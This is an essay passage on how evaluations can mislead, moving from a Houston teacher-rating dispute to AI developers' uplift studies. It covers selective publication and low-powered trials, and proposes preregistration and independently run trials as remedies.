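The court record in Houston contains more about administrators than about teaching. Administrators had a stake in how many low-rated teachers left. The union alleged that the district made supervisors match their ratings of teachers' lessons to value-added scores. The district denied this, and the judge found that the evidence did not settle the question. If it happened, it removed much of the benefit of having two measures. Averaging two ratings that each have a reliability of 0.4 and unrelated errors gives a reliability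 of 0.57. If one rating is copied from the other, reliability stays at 0.4, but the two appear to confirm each other.

Companies often run uplift studies on their own models, which can limit what gets tested and published. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, and whether researchers can secure the right to publish may depend on their bargaining power with the developer. Anthropic says that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping a trial is reasonable if Anthropic has judged the model correctly, but it also removes one way to check that judgment.

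The idea that developers deliberately design trials to find no effect is only conjecture. They could do so without falsifying anything, by recruiting few people, giving them little time or training, or choosing tasks that almost nobody can finish. Those choices can also have innocent causes, such as a tight budget. A developer might just as well want a large effect, to advertise how capable its model is.

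Selective publication could mislead people even if every trial were honest. If AI truly doubled completion, one trial of Active Site's size would have a 61% chance of a null result. A developer that ran two such trials would have an 85% chance of at least one null result, and could publish only that one. If developers publicly registered each trial before it started, including its size and the result that would trigger safeguards, outsiders could see which trials were never published. Righetti also suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials or government AI safety institutes could run them, so that no developer would have to be the only judge of its own model.
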